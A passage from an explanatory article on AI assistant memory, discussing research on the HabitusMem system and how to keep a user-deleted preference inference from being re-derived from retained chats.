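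There is less evidence on preferences. Lu and colleagues trained one version of *HabitusMem* to record evidence, scope and status with each claim, and another to write plain text. The extra fields raised accuracy on personal questions by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points with two agents, but results on tasks that required tools were mixed. The researchers removed all three fields together, so the value of recording evidence alone is unknown.

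### Keeping a deleted inference from coming back

If the cook deletes "User prefers short answers" but keeps the chat about the egg, the next summary of her chats could produce the same note. Deleting the chat would prevent this, but she may want to keep it. The system could instead record that she rejected this inference from that message, and stop counting the message as evidence for it. If she asked for brevity again on another evening, the preference would be at most 25% probable, compared with 50% if the old request still counted.

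That record would itself contain something she wanted removed. *HabitusMem* limits this problem: when a user asks it to forget a preference, it stores only the topic and an instruction not to use or mention the preference. But it rebuilds its memory from the conversation history each time. In one of its two main tests, it read only the beginning of each history, so it could have seen an early remark and missed a later request to forget it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still makes mistakes with withdrawn preferences.

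This repair has less evidence behind it than the others. *HabitusMem*'s tests include users who ask the system in conversation to forget something, and it can find that request if it reads far enough. Someone who deletes a note on a settings page leaves no such request in the chat, so the product has to record the deletion and check that record before drawing the inference again.
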